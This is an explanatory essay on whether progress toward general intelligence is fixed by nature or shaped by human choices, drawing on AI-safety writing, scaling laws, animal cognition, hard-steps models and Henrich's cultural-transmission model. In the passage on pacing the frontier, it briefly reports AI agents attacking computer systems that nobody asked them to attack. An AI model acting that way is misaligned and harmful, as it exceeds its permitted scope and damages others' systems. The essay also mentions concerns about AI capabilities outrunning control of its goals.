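# Is progress toward general intelligence channelled by nature or made by human effort?

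## The claim, the rival view and what would tell them apart

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many fields. The human mind is the usual example, since the same kind of brain can learn medicine, plumbing or chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with comparable breadth, although researchers and companies define the term in conflicting ways. Several companies are trying to build such a machine, and their progress has revived an old argument about technology. Some writers hold the channelled view, that physics, logic and the structure of problems determine which capabilities are possible and roughly in what order they arrive, whoever does the work. Others hold the contingent view, that gains in capability depend on particular human choices, effort, institutions and accidents, and could have turned out differently.

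In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe the best-known disputes about AI's future as philosophical disagreements, more about how technology changes than about the machines themselves. This fairly describes how the argument has usually gone. Both sides can improve it by stating what they expect to find before they look at the evidence.

### What an attractor is

Holders of the channelled view often borrow a term from physics. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many different starting points, and the set of those starting points is its basin. A pendulum with some friction is the standard example. However hard the first push, the swings shrink and the pendulum ends up hanging straight down. *The Language of Dynamical Systems*, a chapter of physics lecture notes, gives the equation of motion:

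d²θ/dt² + η dθ/dt + (g/l) sin θ = 0

Here θ is the angle from the vertical, l the length of the pendulum, g the pull of gravity and η the strength of the friction. From almost every combination of starting angle and speed, the pendulum comes to rest at θ = 0. The exceptions are the exact combinations that bring it to balance upright, which cover zero area on a chart of all possible starting angles and speeds.

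A pendulum needs friction to have an attractor. Without friction, it keeps its energy and repeats the arc it began with, so a difference between two starts never fades. Anyone who claims that minds or societies have an attractor therefore needs to identify a process that, like friction, removes the differences between starting points. Outside effort can change where a process ends up, as well as how fast it gets there. For example, a pendulum driven gently by a motor settles into a steady swing at the motor's rhythm, while a strongly driven one can move chaotically.

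The mathematician Milnor's 1985 definition of an attractor sets a low threshold. A set of states counts as an attractor if a starting point picked at random has some positive chance of ending there, and if no smaller set within it would attract the same starting points. A landscape with two valleys has two attractors, and a ball's starting position determines which one it rolls into. So general intelligence could be an attractor without being inevitable. Inevitability would also require a very large basin, which is the set of starting points that lead to the attractor.

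### Three forms of the channelled view

The claim about minds is that learning processes pushed hard enough arrive at the same general ability. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety non-profit, wrote in 2022 that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well". An AI system may be trained on video games, simulated worlds and questions in English. These tasks look different, but they all reward accurate beliefs and useful plans, so the system learns the same things about how to think from each of them. Soares holds that a simple logical structure underlies these lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie every fact about pooling and dividing bags of apples. A system that has learned enough particular cases will tend to pick up the structure, and can then handle cases that nobody trained it on. Soares adds that natural selection found general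 intelligence without foresight, though Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), thinks human evolution is a poor analogy for AI training.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, explained the mechanism behind this account in *AGI Ruin* (June 2022). A system with a wrong belief, or a faulty way of forming beliefs, makes wrong predictions, and training corrects the fault. Systems that begin with different mistakes should therefore move toward the same small set of answers about what the world is like and how to find out. Yudkowsky thinks this simple core is why general intelligence exists at all, rather than just a collection of unrelated special-purpose tricks.

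Neither writer extends the claim to goals. Soares calls a system's goal the "free parameter" of the well, because mistaken physics leads to failed predictions but an odd goal need not. Two systems could converge completely in ability and still have different goals. The claim also doesn't require anyone to reach the bottom of the well. Soares notes that humans far outperform chimpanzees at many tasks without reasoning especially well in any absolute sense.

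Soares's argument is conceptual, and he admits it is hard to check. He writes that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might seeing AI pass certain thresholds of capability without the sudden broadening he expects. But he cannot specify those thresholds in advance, and he thinks most of the early evidence is already in, so people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. He was defending a wider forecast, that AI's abilities will outrun its builders' control of its goals. The narrower claim, that different learners end up alike, is easier to test. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a later piece from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that intelligence consists of many skills and claims only that they overlap substantially. That overlap is compatible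 with either a single core or a large bundle of skills that happen to share some parts.

The claim about the AI recipe is that it is so simple that powerful systems emerge almost spontaneously once enough data and computing power come together. Its best-known statement is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei thinks the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", and perhaps from the moment people learned to control fire. He relies more on experience than on theory. He and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's error to its compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run it), size or training data. He reports that as developers added compute and training tasks, their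 systems improved predictably at nearly every measurable cognitive skill.

Amodei also makes a different kind of argument in this passage. If one company does not build powerful AI, he writes, others will do so nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. The reasons are money, military advantage and the lack of any means of enforcing a halt. These could make AI very hard to stop even if the recipe were complicated, and the recipe could be simple even if nobody wanted to pay for it, so evidence for one argument is not evidence for the other.

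Applied to the history of technology, the channelled view is that societies invent roughly the same things in roughly the same order, as the founders of the automation company Mechanize have argued.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Every sufficiently trained mind might converge on the same ability, even if most societies never build a computer to train one on. Or data and compute might reliably yield powerful machines whose skills have no common core. The claim about the recipe would then be true and the claim about minds false.

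### The contingent view

The contingent view also has separable parts, one of which is that there may be no single target to reach. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence, the usual model of generality, is specialised. Evolution tuned people for survival in the physical world, so walking feels easy and chess feels hard, even though chess has proved much easier for computers. The paper gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history. Programs that play far better than he does are not especially difficult to write. Carlsen is good at chess for a human being, and people mistake this for being good at chess in absolute terms because they cannot see what human minds are unable to do.

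Goldfeder and colleagues add a mathematical argument from the "no free lunch" theorem, published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997, which implies that no single learning method is best for every problem. The assumptions that make a method better on some problems make it worse on others, and a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected that this line of thought confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general in the way a computer is, because it can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

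That answer counts against the claim that brains are general without limit, but less so against the claim about minds. The theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, including the vast majority that have no pattern to learn, while Yudkowsky's simple core concerns environments with a good deal of structure, such as ours. A method could lose on average over all conceivable worlds and still be the one that every successful learner in this world finds. Goldfeder and colleagues' rival ideal also leaves the question open. They want machines that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and they would judge such machines by how quickly they adapt to new tasks. The dispute is over whether fast adaptation in medicine and fast adaptation in engineering draw on the same machinery. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence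 and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025), call the belief in one universal process "intelligence realism". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defends the opposite view, that general intelligence is an ability to achieve many goals in many environments, with no unified capacity behind it. On this view, a machine may combine superhuman insight with blunders that few people would make.

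The other part of the contingent view accepts that the target is fixed but holds that only human effort can reach it. In *Human-level AI is not inevitable* (2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely writes that technology is the product of deliberate human choices, and that people can shape the forces behind those choices and have done so before. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the same case against strong technological determinism, the doctrine that technology develops by its own logic and dictates social change. It argues that institutions, interests and shared meanings help to steer technology from the start. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines an essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to show how writing about AI can obscure this steering. Altman begins the story of AI with people learning to melt sand into computer chips, and says of the method behind AI that "it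 worked". A sentence such as "we bet that it would work" would have acknowledged the firms and their decisions.

An analysis of wording can show that somebody made a choice, but not that the choice mattered, because another firm might have made the same bet a year later. This is Amodei's point about rivals, and it is a serious one. A defender of the contingent view can reply that the existence of so many rivals is itself a product of history. Fisher and Severini observe that belief in AI's transforming power creates pressure to be first. If several companies race because they have all read the same forecasts, each is replaceable as much because of a shared belief as because of a law of nature.

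### What is reached, in what order, and when

The word "inevitable" can refer to what people or machines reach, the order in which they reach it, or when they reach it, and the answer can differ for each. For small swings of the pendulum, friction shrinks the arc in proportion to e^(−ηt/2). With the friction η at 0.1 per second, the swing takes about 92 seconds to fall to a hundredth of its starting size. Doubling the friction cuts this to about 46 seconds but leaves the resting place unchanged. Similarly, a person can consistently believe that nature fixes what is reached and that the date depends heavily on human effort.

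Amodei now holds something close to this combination. In January 2026 he called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable", though he favoured denying chips to authoritarian states to delay them by a few years. By September he had changed his mind about slowing it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if they spent it on safety research. His reasons were the growing role of AI in building its own successors and an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still held that stopping or pausing is both infeasible and undesirable, and proposed legal speed limits.

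Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including senior executives, had signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories evidently agree with him that the date could be moved. Their signatures are evidence of what insiders believe, but they do not show that such tools would work.

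Some steps must logically come before others. Nobody could have built a processor out of transistors before the transistor existed, for example, and both views predict this. A common order therefore supports the channelled view only where the steps could have come in a different order.

The channelled view also becomes untestable if it allows any length of delay, because any failure to reach general intelligence can then be explained by saying that people would have got there eventually. To be testable, the claim needs a time limit, or at least a statement of how much effort should be enough.

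### Four tests

Four kinds of evidence bear on the dispute, and shared causes are a problem for all of them. Two results can agree because they had a common input, such as the same papers, data or staff, even if there is no attractor.

The oldest test is independent rediscovery. The channelled view holds that nature fixes what there is to find, so it predicts that multiple discovery (the same finding or invention made independently by two or more people or groups) will be common, with short gaps between the finders once the prerequisites exist. The contingent view predicts few duplicates, and useful inventions that went unmade for centuries although the materials were available. But two finders seldom start from nothing. If both had read the same paper the month before, their agreement may reflect the paper more than nature. Publication can also reduce the number of duplicates, because most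 people stop looking for a result once somebody announces it. A lack of duplicates is therefore weak evidence for the contingent view in a field that publishes quickly.

The test closest to the pendulum example is to look for processes that begin far apart and end up alike, such as neural networks with different designs or societies on separate continents. If progress is channelled, the differences should shrink as learning or development goes on, whereas if it is contingent, they should persist or settle into several stable patterns. But two networks with different designs may end up alike because they learned from the same internet text. A stricter test would remove every mention of a particular science from a model's training data, give the model the problems that first prompted that science, and see whether it rediscovers the science.

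The versions of the channelled view differ on how progress responds to effort. On the strictest version, progress keeps its own schedule, so doubling the budget or halving the staff should make little difference. The contingent view predicts that progress will speed up with effort and stall without it. A milder channelled view, with a fixed destination but a movable date, predicts the same thing, so a strong response refutes the strict version but not the mild one. Effort and progress can also rise together because investors fund fields that already look promising, even if the money achieves nothing. The informative cases are therefore those in which effort jumped for some outside reason, such as a war.

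One way to test the two views is to see whether a capability returns after a society loses a technique or a research field loses its funding for twenty years. The channelled view predicts that the capability will come back, and by a similar route if the order of steps is also fixed. The contingent view allows that it may stay lost or that something different will replace it. A recovery is weaker evidence for the channelled view if objects or knowledge survived the interruption. A workshop that rebuilds a lost machine from an old specimen has copied it, and people who have heard even a rumour that the machine once existed have reason to think the search is worthwhile.

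### How much an agreement is worth

Bayes' rule quantifies the problem of shared causes. It updates the odds that the channelled view is right about a case by multiplying them by the probability of the evidence if that view is right, divided by its probability if the contingent view is right. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements.

Suppose two research teams reach the same result. If they share inputs, because they read the same papers and hire from the same laboratories, the probability that they agree would be 0.6 on the channelled view and 0.4 on the contingent view, a ratio of 1.5. If they are isolated from each other, agreement would be less likely on both views, at 0.5 and 0.05, but the ratio would be 10. The table starts from even odds and adds two cases in which an observer believes the teams were isolated but cannot be sure.

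| Situation | Chance of agreement, channelled view | Chance of agreement, contingent view | Ratio | Belief in the channelled view, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared inputs | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Isolated teams | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 91% |
| Probably isolated (10% chance of shared inputs) | 0.51 | 0.085 | 6 | 86% |
| Possibly isolated (50% chance of shared inputs) | 0.55 | 0.225 | 2.4 | 71% |

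How much a result should change belief depends on the ratio of the two probabilities rather than the size of either one alone. Different results from the isolated teams would also have been evidence. They had a probability of 0.5 under the channelled view and 0.95 under the rival view, so they would have lowered belief in the channelled view from 50% to about 34%.

If all the teams read the same papers, their agreements are not independent, so additional agreements add less evidence than they would if they were independent. Six independent agreements, each with the ratio for teams with shared inputs, would multiply to a ratio of about 11, slightly higher than the ratio for one agreement between isolated teams. In the extreme case, where one paper led every team to the same answer, the other five agreements add nothing to the first.

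Small doubts about whether the teams were isolated also weaken the evidence considerably. A one-in-ten chance that they had shared inputs cuts the ratio from 10 to 6. On the contingent view, a match is eight times as likely with shared inputs (0.4) as without them (0.05), so shared inputs would account for nearly half of all matches even if they were present in only a tenth of cases.

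## How humans came to have technology: brains, culture and lost tools

Human prehistory is the only known case of a general intelligence arising and then building technology, so both the claim about minds and the claim about technology have to account for it.

### The argument from evolution

Soares supports his idea of an attractor by noting that natural selection reached general intelligence without foresight. People then excelled at tasks that natural selection had never rewarded in their ancestors. They landed on the Moon, for example, without generations of selection for rocket engineering. With their machines, people now outdo every other animal in airspeed, altitude and the weight they can carry, and Soares points out that the curves for such measures bend sharply upward when humans arrive.

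Soares also lists the replies he usually gets, but doesn't answer them in his essay. Natural selection may be a clumsy optimiser, humans may not have risen so far above the existing trend, or their power may have come from the invention of culture rather than from anything in the individual brain. The reply about culture weakens his argument most, because it offers another explanation for the same bend in the curves.

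Human existence proves that natural selection can produce general intelligence, but it is poor evidence of how readily this happens. Any species that can ask how intelligence evolved must belong to a lineage in which it did, so people would make the same observation whether evolution produces such a species on most habitable planets or on one in a billion. Evidence about how readily intelligence evolves has to come from other lineages.

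Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI safety who shares much of Soares's outlook, makes a stronger claim, that general intelligence is all-or-nothing. He compares it to Turing-completeness. A machine is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Any such machine can imitate any other, which a machine that falls just short cannot do, however fast it runs. Ruthenis thinks a general mind can likewise model any situation, including kinds its past did not prepare it for, and plan with that model. On his account, nearly all humans have this ability and other animals lack it. A superintelligence would have it too, and would differ from people in resources such as memory and in its power to rewrite its own instincts.

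Ruthenis says that if he were wrong, he would expect animals to vary much more in how they think. Octopuses, for example, would often carry out sequences of actions that benefited them in ways no human could work out. People would cope worse with unfamiliar problems and would never understand some parts of nature. He argues that people can in fact always explain an animal's behaviour, and that scientists have yet to find anything they cannot model.

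These observations also fit a gradual account. In the 1790s Lazzaro Spallanzani showed that blinded bats still avoid obstacles, but nobody could explain how until the late 1930s, when Donald Griffin used a microphone sensitive to sounds too high for human ears. Generations of naturalists had brains as good as Griffin's, but they lacked his equipment and the physics behind it. Ruthenis can answer that people did eventually solve the puzzle, which no bat could have done. But people had a scientific tradition to draw on, so their success doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to the individual mind.

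The comparison with computing is also weak because Turing-completeness is very easy to achieve, and some systems with only a handful of rules have it. If general cognition is just as easy to achieve, many animals may have crossed the threshold long ago, and the gap between crows and people needs a different explanation. Ruthenis himself accepts that *Homo sapiens* spent thousands of years hunting and gathering after reaching its modern brain size. He thinks a mind needs time to grow into its abilities. If so, something other than the threshold must have determined when technology took off.

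### Complex cognition in separate lineages

If general intelligence is an attractor in evolution, distantly related animals should have moved toward it, and several have, at least part of the way. Crows match some primates in cognitive ability, according to the *NSF Workshop Report*, a 2025 survey of how scientists measure intelligent behaviour in animals. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a review from the same year, puts corvids (the crow family) and parrots level with chimpanzees, although the birds' brains weigh 1 to 25 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs about 400.

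Birds and mammals last had a common ancestor about 324 million years ago, and their forebrains have since become very different. Yet the review identifies four features that both groups evolved separately: large numbers of neurons in the areas that combine information, a prefrontal cortex or a region that does the same work, a dense supply of the chemical messenger dopamine to those areas, and patterns of activity that can hold something in working memory. The review suggests that evolution may have few other ways to build a clever brain. This is what the claim about minds predicts, although two lineages are a small sample.

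The argument depends on birds and mammals having evolved this machinery separately, rather than inheriting it from their common ancestor. Two papers in *Science* addressed this in February 2025. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared the embryos of chicks, geckos and mice. The pallium is the part of the forebrain that includes the mammalian cortex. In all three animals it contains a circuit in which one group of neurons receives signals from the senses, a second combines them, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. The circuits look so alike that some researchers had concluded all three animals inherited them from an ancestor that lived some 320 million years ago.

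To find out, the team traced how each circuit forms. They injected embryos with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA, to see where neurons born on a particular day ended up. In one of the chick's two circuits, the receiving neurons are among the earliest to form, whereas in the mouse other cortical neurons form first. The chick and mouse circuits also grow from different parts of the embryonic brain. In mammals, the region that builds this chick circuit mostly produces the amygdala and areas for smell. A single type of stem cell can make every neuron of the mouse circuit, but the chick circuit requires at least two types, in different places. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the circuits evolved separately and converged on a similar function.

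They then simulated how the networks grow, adding neurons on each species' own timetable. Both timetables produced similar spontaneous activity and brought a mathematical measure of the network's structure close to its maximum. Shuffling the order in which the stations formed generally lowered that measure. These results suggest that similar demands shaped both brains, though the simulation treats the wiring as largely random.

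The separation was not complete. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found that inhibitory neurons, which quieten their neighbours, are much the same in chick and mouse, while the excitatory neurons that carry signals along the circuit differ. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in the companion paper, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, where they compared catalogues of cell types from chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds share most of their inhibitory types with the other animals. Their excitatory types match in the hippocampus, an area important for memory, but have diverged elsewhere.

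Biologists also disagree somewhat about what counts as separate evolution. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that two animals can have inherited a circuit from a common ancestor only if their embryos build it in the same way. Some biologists instead go by the genes active in the mature cells, and would class certain similarities as inherited.

A researcher quoted in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025) compared the result to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison is apt, partly because it shows the limits of the finding. Birds and bats evolved flight separately, but their wings both developed from a forelimb inherited from the same four-limbed ancestor. Their brains likewise began with a common stock of inhibitory neurons and chemical messengers, so the similar circuits have a shared cause. The circuits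 in the study also handle sensory information, and reasoning may depend on different ones. *Conscious birds*, another 2025 review, reports that birds have layers and columns like those of the mammalian cortex, but only in the sensory areas. If crows reason with tissue that lacks this layout, then rather different brain structures can produce similar abilities, which would support the claim about minds better than similar circuits would.

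Octopuses are a clearer case because their lineage split from ours much earlier. They are molluscs, yet they use tools and solve problems. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) points out that their last common ancestor with mammals was probably a tiny and quite unintelligent marine worm. The paper also collects evidence of tool use in primates, other mammals and crows, and of gaze-following in wolves, dogs, monkeys and apes. It describes animal cognition as a continuum in which species differ mostly by degree.

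The evidence from animals supports a modest version of the claim about minds. Flexible problem-solving has evolved several times, by very different routes in different brains. This evidence is less favourable to Ruthenis, whose argument needs a gap between humans and everything else. It also doesn't show that these lineages were heading toward human-level ability. They could have been approaching several separate peaks, each sufficient for a crow's or an octopus's way of life.

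### Why only one lineage built a technology

Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, but only humans have a cumulative technology, in which each generation adds to a large inherited stock of techniques. There are two broad explanations for why cumulative technology arose only once. It may have been very improbable, or something may have stopped it from arising again.

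In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligent life is improbable, using what became known as the hard-steps model. He compared the time it took humans to appear on Earth, about 4.5 billion years, with the roughly 10 billion years for which the Sun will burn steadily. The two figures are surprisingly close, given that one depends on biology and the other on the physics of stars. If intelligent life usually evolved quickly, Carter reasoned, people should have found themselves on a much younger planet. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, the match would be a coincidence. He preferred a third possibility, that intelligent life normally takes far longer to evolve than a star allows. Most planets would then never produce it, and on the few that did, it would tend to arrive late. Carter attributed this to one or two improbable "hard steps", and his candidates were the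 genetic code and the final development of the human brain.

The model can be used to estimate the number of such steps. Suppose a planet remains habitable for a time T and intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order. On the rare planets where all of them happen, the last occurs on average at

nT/(n + 1)

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, takes T for Earth to be about 5.7 billion years, because the brightening Sun will end complex life long before it burns out. On that figure, humans arrived 80% of the way through, which fits n = 4. But Watson adds that evolution could not always move straight on to the next step. For example, after bacteria began to release oxygen, it took hundreds of millions of years to build up in the air. If such delays total D, the expected date becomes (nT + D)/(n + 1). With D at 1.5 billion years, the expected date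 is 4.3 billion years for two steps and 4.65 billion for three. Humans actually arrived at about 4.56 billion years, between the two.

Mills and colleagues think there may have been no hard steps. In their account, humans arrived late because Earth was unfit for them for most of its history. People cannot live permanently in air with less than about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen, and open fires need about 88%. The atmosphere reached these levels reliably only around 400 million years ago, so it has suited humans for about the last 9% of the planet's history. Carter had said it was hard to think of a reason for such a delay, but oxygen is an obvious one.

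They also suggest two reasons why a probable event could look unique. Other lineages may have made the same innovation and then died out without leaving evidence. Or the first species to succeed may have shut out later ones by taking over the available resources or changing the environment, which biologists call "pulling up the ladder". Human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives, including Neanderthals, before modern humans came to dominate. Mills and colleagues do not claim that they have refuted the hard-steps model or that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable.

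Their argument works better for the early history of life than for technology. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years, and therefore counts the human combination of traits as an unlikely step. Even if the oxygen limit shortens that period to 400 million years, the oldest known stone tools, at about 3.3 million years, fall within its last 1%. Humans may have prevented other species from developing technology after them, but they cannot have stopped any that came before. Mills and colleagues note that an industrial civilisation from the distant past might have left no recognisable trace, so we cannot prove that none existed, but this is no reason to believe that one did.

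Some researchers think the difficulty lies in language. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue that symbolic language and the genetic code pose the same kind of problem. A code and its interpreter are useless without each other, so both must emerge together, along with some feedback that keeps them matched. For example, a word for something out of sight helps nobody until listeners can understand it, and until then natural selection does little to favour listeners who could.

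Prokopenko and colleagues propose that evolution approaches such a transition through a saddle point, which is shaped like a mountain pass. A ball rolling exactly along the ridge comes to rest at the pass, but one that starts slightly to either side rolls down into a valley. A saddle therefore draws in a narrow set of paths and repels the rest, unlike an attractor, which draws in everything around it. In this proposal, the attractors are stable ways of life without symbolic language, and most lineages would settle into one of them. The proposal is a conjecture supported by a game-theoretic model, and history contains only one crossing of the language threshold to check it against. It does show that clever animals could be common while technological ones remain rare, and that natural laws could fix what lies beyond the pass without pushing many lineages through it.

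### Culture as the rival explanation

Language also lets people pass on what they have learned, and in the rival account this is the main source of human power. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, set out that account in 2023 in reply to arguments like Soares's. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies. Its genes pass on only the slight statistical effect of which animals had more offspring. Once humans could teach their children, part of what each generation learned survived.

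Pope roughly calculates that a brain adjusting itself twice a second for a generation of 20 years makes about 1.2 billion adjustments, while evolution makes one. If just one ten-thousandth of this learning reached the next generation, information would still build up through culture about 100,000 times as fast as through genes. The calculation treats every adjustment as equally valuable, so the exact figure means little, but the gap would remain wide even if the estimate were far off. It would explain a sudden rise in human power without a sudden change in the brain. Pope concludes that human evolution is no guide to AI. Developers do train each new system from scratch, but they already put most of their computing power into the system's own learning, so he sees no untapped source of improvement like the one culture gave humans.

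The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has made the fullest case for culture. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people, who lived well there, gave them food made from a fern called nardoo. When the explorers prepared it themselves, they skipped some of the traditional steps that make it safe. They grew weaker however much they ate, and both died. They had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha and a strong motive to use it, but nobody could have worked out the recipe in a few weeks.

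Further evidence comes from an experiment published in 2007, in which Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave a long series of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from others. This is roughly what we would expect if the human advantage begins with social learning and grows from there.

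Transmission alone cannot be the whole explanation, because a culture that copied everything equally well would preserve its mistakes along with its discoveries. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes objects that Pope dwells on transmission and neglects two other requirements. People must also select the better ideas and be able to keep building on them without limit. Byrnes imagines mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, without being given any new information, because they can tell which ideas make sense.

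Culture also depends on the learner's brain. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son, but she never learned to speak. So a cultural explanation must still include some change in the brain. That change might have been as modest as a greater willingness and ability to copy, and the breadth of modern human skill might have come later from what there was to copy.

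### Henrich's model of gaining and losing skills

If technology depends on culture, a society should be able to lose it even when its members remain just as intelligent. In 2004 Henrich published a mathematical model of how this could happen. In each generation, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation, whose skill is z. Some skill is usually lost in copying, so a learner's most likely result is z − a, and b measures the spread of results. Most learners end up less skilled than the person they copied, but a few do better through luck or insight.

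Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that a learner ends up with a skill of x or less is

F(x) = exp(−e^(−(x − z + a)/b))

The best of the N learners has a skill of x or less only if all of them do. For independent learners, the probability of that is F(x) multiplied by itself N times:

F(x)^N = exp(−N e^(−(x − z + a)/b)) = exp(−e^(−(x − z + a − b ln N)/b))

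This is the original curve moved upward by b ln N. The mean of a Gumbel distribution lies 0.577b above its peak, so the best learner has an expected skill of z − a + b(0.577 + ln N). The next generation copies that person. Average skill always trails the person being copied by the same expected amount, so it changes at the same rate as the best:

change per generation = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

A larger population helps because it contains more chances of an exceptional learner, whom everyone else can then copy. Skill holds steady when the two parts of the formula cancel out, which happens at

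N = exp(a/b − 0.577)

| Difficulty of the skill (a/b) | Learners who match their teacher | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 1 in 150 | 83 |
| 7 | about 1 in 1,100 | 616 |
| 9 | about 1 in 8,100 | 4,550 |
| 11 | about 1 in 60,000 | 33,600 |

Each extra point of difficulty multiplies the required population by e, or about 2.7. With 616 learners, a skill of difficulty 7 holds steady, while one of difficulty 9 declines by 2b each generation. The people are equally clever in both cases. A society below the threshold would still produce an occasional master, but not often enough to make up for what the others lose.

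### Tasmania

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there with one of the simplest toolkits anthropologists have recorded. They had no bone tools, fitted clothing, fishing nets, boomerangs or spear-throwers, although people on the mainland had all of these. Some of this simplicity developed after the island was cut off. Older layers of Tasmanian sites contain bone tools and large quantities of fish bones, but both disappear between about 4,000 and 3,500 years ago.

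In Henrich's explanation, the sea reduced the number of people who could learn from one another. With 4,000 learners, 0.577 + ln N is about 8.9, so the islanders could keep skills up to that difficulty and would slowly lose anything harder. Before the separation, Tasmanians belonged to a much larger network. If it had contained 40,000 learners, the limit would have been about 11.2. Skills between the two limits would have survived on the mainland and decayed on the island.

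The figure of 40,000 is only an illustration. More seriously, nobody has measured a or b for making a bone point or a fishing net, so any loss can be explained afterwards by supposing that the skill was difficult enough. The Tasmanian case is therefore consistent with the model but does not really test it.

In a 2006 critique, the anthropologist Dwight Read doubted that people learn in the way the model assumes, and argued that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on their surroundings than on the size of their population. People who face a short growing season need specialised equipment because they may starve if a hunt fails. Tasmanians lived in a milder climate, with seals, shellfish and land animals to eat, and simple tools may have served them well. Giving up fishing could have been sensible if other food took less work to get. Tasmanians may also never have had every tool on the mainland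 list, since some may have spread across the mainland after the sea cut Tasmania off.

In 2016 Krist Vaesen and three colleagues added further criticisms. They pointed out that people in small societies often learn from their parents, and may have no way to find or study with the best craftsman in the population. If every learner copies a parent, average skill changes by −a + 0.577b per generation, which does not depend on N. They also argued that the archaeological record gives little support to the idea that population size drives changes in technology.

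Henrich replied to Read, and later, with a larger group, to Vaesen and colleagues. He argued that copying the single best person is a simplification, and that population size still has an effect if learners merely tend to prefer skilled teachers. Children may well start by copying their parents and then improve by watching others. This argument has some merit, because if children copied only their parents, average skill at a craft with a difficulty of 7 would fall by 6.4b every generation in a population of any size, and no society could keep the craft. Either copying loses far less skill than Henrich supposed, or people also learn from others besides their parents. Experiments have also produced the predicted effect on a small scale. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2 to 16 people design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at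 preserving the complicated net.

### The islands of Oceania

Comparing real societies of different sizes is a better test than looking at Tasmania alone. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten island societies in Oceania, a region they chose because its people lived in broadly similar environments and fished for much of their food. They used historical accounts to count the types of fishing and foraging tools each society had around the time of European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Larger populations also had more complicated tools, measured by the number of parts.

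A straight line fitted to the logarithms of their figures implies that a population twice as large has about 20% more types of tool. Leaving out Hawaii makes the slope slightly steeper, so the result does not depend on it. But the scatter is wide. Yap had 43 types for fewer than 5,000 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 for about 8,000. Kline and Boyd found some evidence that contact between islands explained part of the variation, as the model would predict if N counts everyone within reach of a good teacher.

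Ten societies is a small sample, and they were not fully independent, since most descended from the same seafaring peoples and started with related tools. Causation could also run the other way, because better fishing equipment can feed more people. Vaesen and colleagues objected mainly that these islanders were farmers. Studies of hunter-gatherers, including several by their co-author Mark Collard, had usually found that environmental risk predicted toolkits better than population did. Tasmanians were hunter-gatherers, so those studies seem more relevant to them.

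Henrich and his colleagues answered that a headcount is a poor measure of N for hunter-gatherers. Their bands exchange visitors and marriage partners over great distances, so somebody in a group of 500 may be learning from thousands. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If researchers cannot measure N independently, they can always explain a small group's many tools by assuming it had distant contacts. Tasmania was unusual because the sea isolated it, so N could not exceed the island's population.

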